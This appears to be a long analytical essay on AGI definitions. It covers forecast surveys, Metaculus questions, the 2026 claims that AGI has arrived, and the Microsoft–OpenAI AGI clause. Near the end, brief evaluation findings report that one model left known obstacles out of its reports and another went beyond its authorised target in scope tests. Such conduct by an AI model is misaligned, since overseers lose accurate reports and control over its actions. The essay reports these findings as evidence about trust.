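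Toner (2026) thinks it is time to drop the term AGI. She distinguishes two uses for it: predicting a change after which the world will work differently, and pointing out that AI still has a long way to improve. For the first, she recommends describing the change as specifically as possible. Irving's comparison leads to much the same practice for forecasters who keep the term, because they have to say more exactly where the border is as systems get closer to it. A forecaster could ask when a system will first complete 80% of month-long software projects without help, and the answer would be just as useful if the question didn't mention AGI.

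## What forecasts show when the definition changes

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ in who made them, when they were made, and how the question was worded, as well as in how AGI was defined. To isolate the effect of the definition, a researcher would ask similar people about two definitions at the same time. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has come closest to doing this.

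### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year in one of six leading venues for AI research. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. To keep the survey short, they gave some questions only to randomly chosen groups. Two of the questions concerned machines that outperform people at everything:

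- 1,714 people forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- 774 people forecast full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and labour is fully automated when that holds for every occupation.

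AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The two definitions therefore share the same human standard, the same rule about help and the same requirement for complete coverage, and differ mainly in whether they divide work into tasks or jobs.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

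The 69-year gap can't follow from the definitions, because they imply that full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, not after it. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can also do every job. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the survey for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), allows a rough check of how much this matters. Under the original method, the researchers gave full automation of labour a 20% chance by 2051. They gave HLMI more than 50% by then, assuming no disruption. For disruption alone to bring 50% down to 20%, they would have to think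 that a catastrophe for science was at least 60% likely within 28 years. Some may think so, but the typical respondent probably doesn't.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest another possible explanation in their preprint: people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The survey contains some evidence against this. When respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, few seem to have been thinking of physical jobs such as plumbing. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

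The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group forecast when four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be automated last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". If so, the HLMI group underestimated what its definition required.

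### How far the survey dates can be trusted

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, already put full automation 122 years away.

 Later rounds moved both dates, and not always in the same direction:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
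| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Respondents gave the 2042 date two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of an hour. By May 2026, METR was measuring time horizons of at least 16 hours.

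The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Much of that shift comes from how slowly the average curve rises, which lets a small change in confidence move the date a long way. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, the average probability of full automation rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year. If everyone's confidence rose by ten points, the date would come forward by about 20 years. The same rise would move the HLMI date by only about five years, because that curve goes from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047.

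The average forecast of 2116 also represents few respondents' views. Adamczewski found that many respondents gave full automation by 2080 and by 2100 a probability near zero, while many others gave it one near 100%.

How AI Impacts asked for the numbers mattered too. Half the respondents named the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of the event by a given year. The median raw answers were:

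| What the respondent supplied | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| the year with a 50% chance | 2043 | 2093 |
| the chance by 2043 | 30% | 2% |

A group that thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2043 would have answered 50% in the second row. Across all the answers, the implied date for HLMI was 34 years away when people gave probabilities and 17 years away when they gave years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

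Adamczewski would also combine the forecasts for the two definitions, since they describe nearly the same event. With his preferred method, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that people will otherwise quote whichever date they like. Of seven articles he found that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A combined forecast prevents that, but it also hides the fact that a change of wording moved the date by decades, which is the most useful finding for anyone interested in definitions.

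A large change in a definition can also have almost no effect on the forecast date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which machines had to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060. For a definition that covers every task, AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Dropping the hardest tenth of the tasks should make the date earlier, but the dates are nearly the same, so many respondents were probably forecasting their own idea of human-level AI instead of the survey's definition.

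### The two Metaculus questions

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who wants to make them, have more reason to read the wording, because the resolution criteria decide who was right. The site has two long-running questions on AGI. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system, which must meet four conditions, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human", as Our World in Data (2023) quotes them:

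1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a lesser award than the $100,000 one described earlier.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the answers depend on everyday knowledge of the world.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
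4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system must do all of this. Matuschak quotes the clause explaining that "unified" means the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. According to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on any disputed claim.

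The other question is about the first "general" AI system, and its conditions need only be "completable by at least some humans", in the wording copied by *When will the first general AI system be devised*. They are:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
2. It has general robotic abilities, enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions when given suitable hardware.
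3. It scores at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, and at least 90% on average.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The general question raises the human standard, adds physical work, and sets both an average and a minimum score. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weak system and October 2032 for the general one, a little over four years apart. The gap doesn't reflect the definitions alone, because forecasters choose which questions to answer. The general question also omits one of the weak question's requirements, playing Montezuma's Revenge, so it isn't simply a stricter version.

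### Why the weak date moved later

When someone opened the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median for the weak question was 18 October 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved nearly three years later, even though AI systems had improved a great deal. It moved partly because the remaining obstacles have little to do with general ability.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest condition, because it is the only one with opponents. A judge can look for anything that gives the machine away, such as a refusal to say something its developer forbids. A person can pass without pretending, but a company has to train its model to pretend to be human, and it has good commercial reasons to train it not to. The Loebner competition no longer runs, so someone would also have to organise an equivalent.

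The SAT condition may be even more awkward, because language models learn from huge collections of text that probably include many old exams, and developers seldom disclose exactly what is in them. A model could answer every question correctly and still not qualify because of its training data, and making it more capable wouldn't change that.

To meet the Montezuma's Revenge condition, a developer would have to spend effort on an old video game. A trader on the prediction market bet against weak AGI in 2025 because of that condition and the requirement for a unified system. The forecast date for weak AGI therefore depends partly on whether people expect anyone to run the tests. Weak AGI could also be declared suddenly, if a developer claimed success and the three judges accepted the claim.

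Forecast dates can also move later just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening every month, with a median wait of two years. If a year passes and nothing happens, her median wait is still two years, so her date is a year later although she hasn't changed her mind. Forecasters who expect progress to speed up should see their dates slip more slowly.

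The passage of time alone doesn't explain the changes in forecasts for the general question. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. By that October, the median was June 2033, as listed on the page for the weak question, written by Anthony (2020). In March 2026, Longterm Wiki copied a median of September 2032.

| Date of reading | Median forecast | Wait |
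|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years 2 months |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7 years 8 months |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6 years 6 months |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years 3 months |

The wait grew by two and a half years in eight months and then shrank by more than a year. These changes are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In October 2025, the middle half of the pooled forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. The number of forecasters also rose from about 1,500 to 1,900 over the whole period, so new participants could have moved the median even if no one changed their mind.

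### An expert panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public. Its definition of AGI is much stricter than either Metaculus question about the work a system must do. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

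In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

People often quote 2050 without the condition that it happens before 2100. If an expert gives a 20% chance to "not before 2100", the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. The experts were also forecasting what the panel will agree on, which could lag behind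 what systems can do.

The institute also asked the same panel when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030. Narrowing the definition moved the same group's date 20 years earlier, or more if we use the unconditional figure. This is better evidence than the AI Impacts gap because the panel's other threshold is much broader, covering nearly everything that top professionals do at a desk.

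The 20 years also depend on how slowly the experts expected AI to improve. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. A date of 2030 allows about four years for that, or 20 months per doubling, whereas METR's trends give three to seven months. At 20 months per doubling, getting from eight-hour tasks to year-long ones would take another 13 years, compared with less than three years at four months per doubling.

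The experts may have underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, before the survey closed.

### Forecasts of automated coding

One of the main milestones of AI Futures, a forecasting group, is an "automated coder", which exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids the phrase "human level" and relies on the company's own preference. It compares AI with a whole engineering department, but only for one kind of work. Such a system could arrive long before AGI by the panel's definition, since it wouldn't need to know anything about law or nursing.

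Its original model used METR's coding time horizons to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would need, accounting for improvements in algorithms. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had become slightly earlier and that its model and evidence had improved noticeably. Such a forecast changes when METR revises its measurements, while a survey respondent who answers from a general impression might not notice the revision.

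### One forecaster, several thresholds

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed the timing of several thresholds in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that within two or three years (2025 or 2026), a model could seem like a "generally well educated human" in a conversation of an hour or so. Other thresholds, such as AI doing most AI research or transforming the economy, might come at various times afterwards, he said.

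In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei used a much more demanding definition. "Powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In February 2025 he narrowed the range, saying the country of geniuses would possibly arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

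Amodei's dates for AI that matches an educated person and for a country of geniuses are close together, but this is weak evidence that he thinks the two are about equally hard to build. "Could happen in two or three years" and "as early as 2026" aren't medians, and he made the forecasts more than a year apart, so he may have become more optimistic in between. His belief in fast progress could also explain why the dates are close. Shane Legg's dates for minimal and full AGI, three to six years apart, are easier to compare because he gave them together.

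### What else moves the date

The table compares the definition's effect on forecasts with the effects of other factors. In each row, one main factor changes and the rest stay roughly the same.

| What changes | Dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| tasks or occupations (AI Impacts, 2023) | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| eight-hour software tasks or AGI (expert panel, 2026) | 2030 and 2050 | 20 years |
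| respondent supplies years or probabilities (HLMI, 2023) | 2040 and 2057 | 17 years |
| survey in 2023 or 2022 (HLMI) | 2047 and 2060 | 13 years |
| undergraduate education in Asia or elsewhere (HLMI, 2023) | – | 11 years |
| superforecasters or the public (eight-hour software tasks, 2026) | 2028 and 2037 | 9 years |

Only the 20-year difference comes mainly from a change in definition. The 69-year difference at the top comes from question framing, because the two questions describe nearly the same event. Framing can therefore move a forecast date more than a real change in the standard does, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two surveys to their definitions.

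Expertise affects forecasts less predictably than one might expect. On the eight-hour software question, the experts' date fell between those of the superforecasters and the public. Experts on the same panel also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each individual's uncertainty.

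Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents to a well-known earlier survey, the largest group, came from a conference on AGI. People who work on building general intelligence have probably thought about it more than most, but they are also more likely to believe that it can be built soon. The AI Impacts sample has less of this problem, since only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

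The effect of incentives on forecasts is harder to measure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel with the leaders of AI companies, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A company that needs investors and recruits benefits if people believe its product will soon transform the economy. Its leaders also see unreleased systems and know how much computing power they have ordered, so an honest insider might give an early date too. We can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right. A better test would have company leaders and outside experts forecast the same measurement a year ahead, then check who was closer.

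The wording and reporting of a survey can introduce further errors. The Forecasting Research Institute once described three scenarios for 2030 and asked forecasters what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario was close to AGI, so a sceptic had no suitable answer. The answers were also easy to misread as probabilities. A forecaster who expects 23% of panelists to choose the fastest scenario doesn't necessarily give that scenario a 23% chance. The institute revised its report after this criticism, according to commenters on its *Introducing LEAP*.

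A small October 2026 survey has several of these problems. Cybernews, a technology publication, asked 103 AI researchers about systems that perform a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is between 2029 and 2031, at least eleven years before the latest HLMI date from AI Impacts and about two decades before the expert panel's date for AGI.

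The milder definition probably explains some of that difference. But Cybernews also asked nearly two years after AI Impacts did, surveyed far fewer people, and offered ranges of years, while AI Impacts asked for probabilities. AI Impacts could measure the definition's effect by giving one group in its next survey the Cybernews definition and another group its own, with the same answer format for both. A third group could forecast both definitions side by side, to show whether people give more consistent dates when they can see the difference.

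## Has AGI arrived? The 2026 claims under each definition

Some researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed. During 2026, four academics writing in the journal Nature, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and a well-known investor also said that AGI had arrived, or that they believed it had. They meant different things by the term, and some of them never defined it.

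### The claims and the standards behind them

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI system would be able to do Huang's job. Fridman's test was whether the system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Huang immediately hedged, pointing out that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to stay that valuable. Later in the interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So he thought AI could pass the billion-dollar test as he interpreted it, but not that it could do his job.

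Read that way, the standard largely tests luck. Suppose 100,000 agents each launch an app with a 1 in 100,000 chance of briefly making its company worth a billion dollars. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though each agent is almost certain to fail.

The next claims came with the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that it was not unreasonable to believe we are now in the AGI era, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI, but Brockman said in an interview that people might look back on this period as the time when someone created AGI, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

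Huang then congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, "AGI has arrived." The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post, which also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors that OpenAI used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way, but not the billion-dollar company. The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on the subject, pointed out on 10 September that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

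Brockman's "era" is easier to defend than Huang's "arrived". Bauschard compares it with the smartphone era, which began with a phone that couldn't do most of what phones do now. But a claim about an era is hard to test, because people can judge it only in retrospect.

The investor Marc Andreessen did give a standard. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 were "as smart as a person", and that 99% of the time AI gave him a better answer than almost any expert he could reach. That is strong performance on the questions Andreessen asks, but someone who gives excellent advice may still be unable to do the work.

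Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the arrival much earlier. Quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he argues that AGI came with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Early language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything that someone could put into words, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. On the scale in "Levels of AGI", this makes early language models Emerging AGI, which only has to match an unskilled person. He is right by that standard, but few people who ask whether AGI has arrived are using it.

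### The denials

ARC Prize tested Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 games, and the model nearly mastered them when it could use OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI.

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They chose the tasks before Astra existed, so they could not have picked them because Astra fails them. But if several of the tasks are closer to tests of superintelligence, as Forrester complained, the test is a poor guide to whether a system matches an educated young adult.

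Some other denials also use a standard above the human one, or no human standard at all. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is hardly an objection, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet most definitions in this field. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less than they do, a standard no human could meet.

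In January, Ajeya Cotra had replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to an earlier claim by the writer Dean Ball that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed because people do useful mental work that the model couldn't, such as managing a profitable vending machine. She thought better software around the model would not close all the gaps. Agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which she thought explained why they could beat experts at one-off tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects.

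The AGI Society also argued that a company's achievements may not belong to one system. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for moving fluids. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. If AGI is one system with a broad range of abilities, the proof is evidence about the internal model and only indirectly about Astra.

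VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, during ten days in November. It adds that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. If so, the work would fail a strict test of unaided performance, even though almost no human could have done the AI systems' share.

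### The argument in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most careful case that AGI is already here, in a comment that Nature published in early 2026. Erika Johnson summarises it for UC San Diego, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its main steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
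2. General intelligence is, as a starting point, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It takes breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within them.
3. It doesn't take perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
4. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
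5. No single test is decisive, but passing a series of ever harder tests adds up to strong evidence.
6. Current language models have passed more of these tests than we require of individual people.
7. So current language models have general intelligence.

The tests come in three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues think language models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would disqualify nearly all people.

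Chen and his colleagues' third premise removes several conditions that other definitions include. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as answering accurately but only when asked, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They also say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year, so slow learning doesn't show low intelligence. OpenAI's charter does require autonomy, and Chollet disagrees with them about learning. They could therefore be right about general intelligence even if no system meets the charter's definition.

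*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, rightly criticizes this shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A 15-year-old clearly has general intelligence, but nobody would say she can do most economically valuable work, and an AI company that built her equivalent would not have met its charter's definition of AGI.

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found a related shift in the argument by Chen and his colleagues. They begin with the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. But some of those tasks involve controlling movement, so the demand follows from their own starting point. Chen and his colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. They could avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

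The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the fourth premise. In principle, a large enough look-up table could give a good reply to anything someone typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that she has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off her phone. Using that knowledge is good reasoning and not a bias against machines.

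For someone who cares about what AI can do, it hardly matters whether the table is intelligent. If it replied as well as a lawyer to every possible question, clients would use it. But Maudlin's point about evidence still applies to real systems, because people can test them on only a few tasks. A law graduate who writes one good contract can probably write another, because we know roughly how people acquire that skill. We know much less about why a model succeeded, so its success is weaker evidence that it will write the next contract well.

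### Do the tests measure one thing?

The fifth premise is the most important for measuring AGI. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) object in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a series of tests is only as good as the tests in it, and that the tiers, though added together, do not all measure the same property. Conversation, olympiad problems and scientific discovery might each depend on something different in a machine.

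In late 2026, AI systems could do some very hard tasks but still failed at easier ones. In the month when they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful. A person in one of the highest tiers would probably have designed a useful one. If language models' scores on different tests rose together, as people's do, a system that reached the second tier would rarely fail at anything easier.

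Subasioglu and Subasioglu consider their second objection stronger. A test score reflects both a system's capacity and the material it was trained on, and we can't separate the two from the score alone. We don't call an adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject she has never encountered, and for the same reason we shouldn't be too impressed when a system does well on a subject it has mostly seen before.

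Passing a series of tests can be much weaker evidence of general intelligence if the same training prepares a system for all of them. Suppose a generally intelligent system has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests, and a system without general intelligence has a 30% chance. If the results are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds in favour of general intelligence by 27 (0.9³/0.3³). But if systems without general intelligence pass only because of their training, and training that covers one test covers all three, their chance of passing all three is still 30%, so the odds rise by a factor of only 2.4 (0.9³/0.3).

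The remedy is to use tests that differ from one another and from anything in the training data. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite ARC-AGI-2, on which systems that had mastered the previous version of the puzzles scored in the low single digits. This example is now weaker, because GPT-5 later scored up to about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 and Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3. A critic can still reply that developers had months to prepare for the format. Even so, Chen and his colleagues have better evidence at the end of 2026 than when they wrote, though it is stronger evidence that models can solve many unfamiliar puzzles than that they can do almost everything a person can.

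### The systems of late 2026 under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest publicly known systems of late 2026. "Unmet" means evidence shows a system falling short, and "untested" means nobody has published the comparison the condition requires. Most of the evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI's research agents.

| Definition | Condition | Verdict | Evidence |
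|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and his colleagues | adequate conversation | met | judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| | expert problem solving in several fields | met | olympiad gold medals; Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
| Huang's reading of Fridman | builds a company that is briefly worth $1 billion | untested | Huang named no such company |
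| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous" | unmet | people intervened in over half of the agents' successful research tasks of four to eight hours |
| | outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | untested | no comparison across the economy; agents alone finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks |
| METR's working definition | automates months-long projects | unmet | a time horizon of about a working week, on software tasks |
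| "Levels of AGI", Competent | median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | untested | strong results in mathematics and coding, but no test of most tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | full marks on ten abilities | untested | by August the project had scored no model newer than GPT-5, at 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | median adult or better on all ten faculties | untested | in March, DeepMind announced a contest to build tests for the five faculties where existing ones are weakest |
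| Chollet | learns new tasks with as few actions as people | met, for one kind of game | Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels |
| | needs no more prior experience than people | unmet | language models train on far more text than anyone could read |
| Educated young adult, without trust | matches her on a broad range of tasks | untested | well above her in mathematics, but no comparison across the range |
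| | succeeds as often as she does | untested | GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of analysis questions right on all five attempts, but no graduates took the test |
| | works with no more help than she gets | untested | frequent interventions, but no matching count for graduates |
| Educated young adult, with trust | all of the above, plus evidence that justifies letting it act alone | unmet | GPT-6.2 Astra leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than its predecessor |

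AGI has arrived by a given definition only if every condition is met, so one unmet condition is enough to rule it out. On this evidence, AGI has arrived by the definition in Nature. It has not arrived by OpenAI's charter, by METR's definition, by Chollet's if we count prior experience, or by the educated-young-adult definition if it includes trust. If trust is left out, we can't yet tell whether AGI has arrived by that last definition.

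Some of these verdicts are debatable. "Highly autonomous" is vague enough that Astra could arguably qualify already, because it can work for hours after one instruction. The verdict on trust would be "untested" if we required a fixed failure rate, since nobody has published a trial long enough to measure one.

OpenAI does have some evidence that Astra can be trusted. The Tribune quotes the company's results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases tested. Zero failures in 300 independent cases would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 100. A good result for one version may also not carry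 over to the next, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Many conditions remain untested, although some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. If a researcher chose 200 office tasks that take a day each and paid five graduates £200 a day to do every one, the human side of the comparison would cost £200,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Month-long tasks would cost about 21 times as much, or £4.2 million. The results would provide much of the evidence needed to settle the three conditions that the table leaves open for the educated young adult. A company that already says AGI has arrived has little reason to fund a study that might contradict it, so someone else would probably have to pay.

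### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but too vaguely for a contract, and Kahn notes that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit reportedly had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached.

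A later agreement, from 2023, defined AGI by profit. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This protected the investors well, because Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could earn enough to pay them in full. But it was a very strange definition of AGI, because a price increase or a price war with competitors could change the arrival date even if the systems' abilities stayed the same.

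In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that no longer depended on AGI.

| What Microsoft gets | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032, but not exclusive |
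| OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | only what Microsoft needs to sell the products |
| Exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud | until AGI | none |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes the clause as one that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. That fits the older agreements better than the October 2025 one, under which Microsoft would have kept the models and lost mainly the research methods, its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Losing that share would still have been serious. A person familiar with the deal told the newspaper that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's product sales. OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion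 in 2025, so Microsoft's share for that year would have been up to $2.6 billion.

If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, Brockman's remarks would not have triggered the clause, because they were his personal opinion. But they would have given Microsoft reason to worry that a formal declaration was coming, and OpenAI would have stood to gain from one. A source close to Microsoft told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". The two companies, which probably knew more about OpenAI's systems than anyone else, chose to replace the AGI clause with dates and a cap.

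### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who study the social effects of AI, would not find this outcome surprising. They argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. They compare it with the atomic bomb, which really was a milestone for the Manhattan Project. Everyone could see that the bomb had exploded, and it affected the war and the world order at once. They expect neither of AGI:

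- **Nobody could observe the moment.** No particular level of ability has special significance, so different definitions will go on giving different answers.
- **The economy would not change at once.** Businesses need years to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work around a new technology. With electricity and computers this took decades, and annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%.
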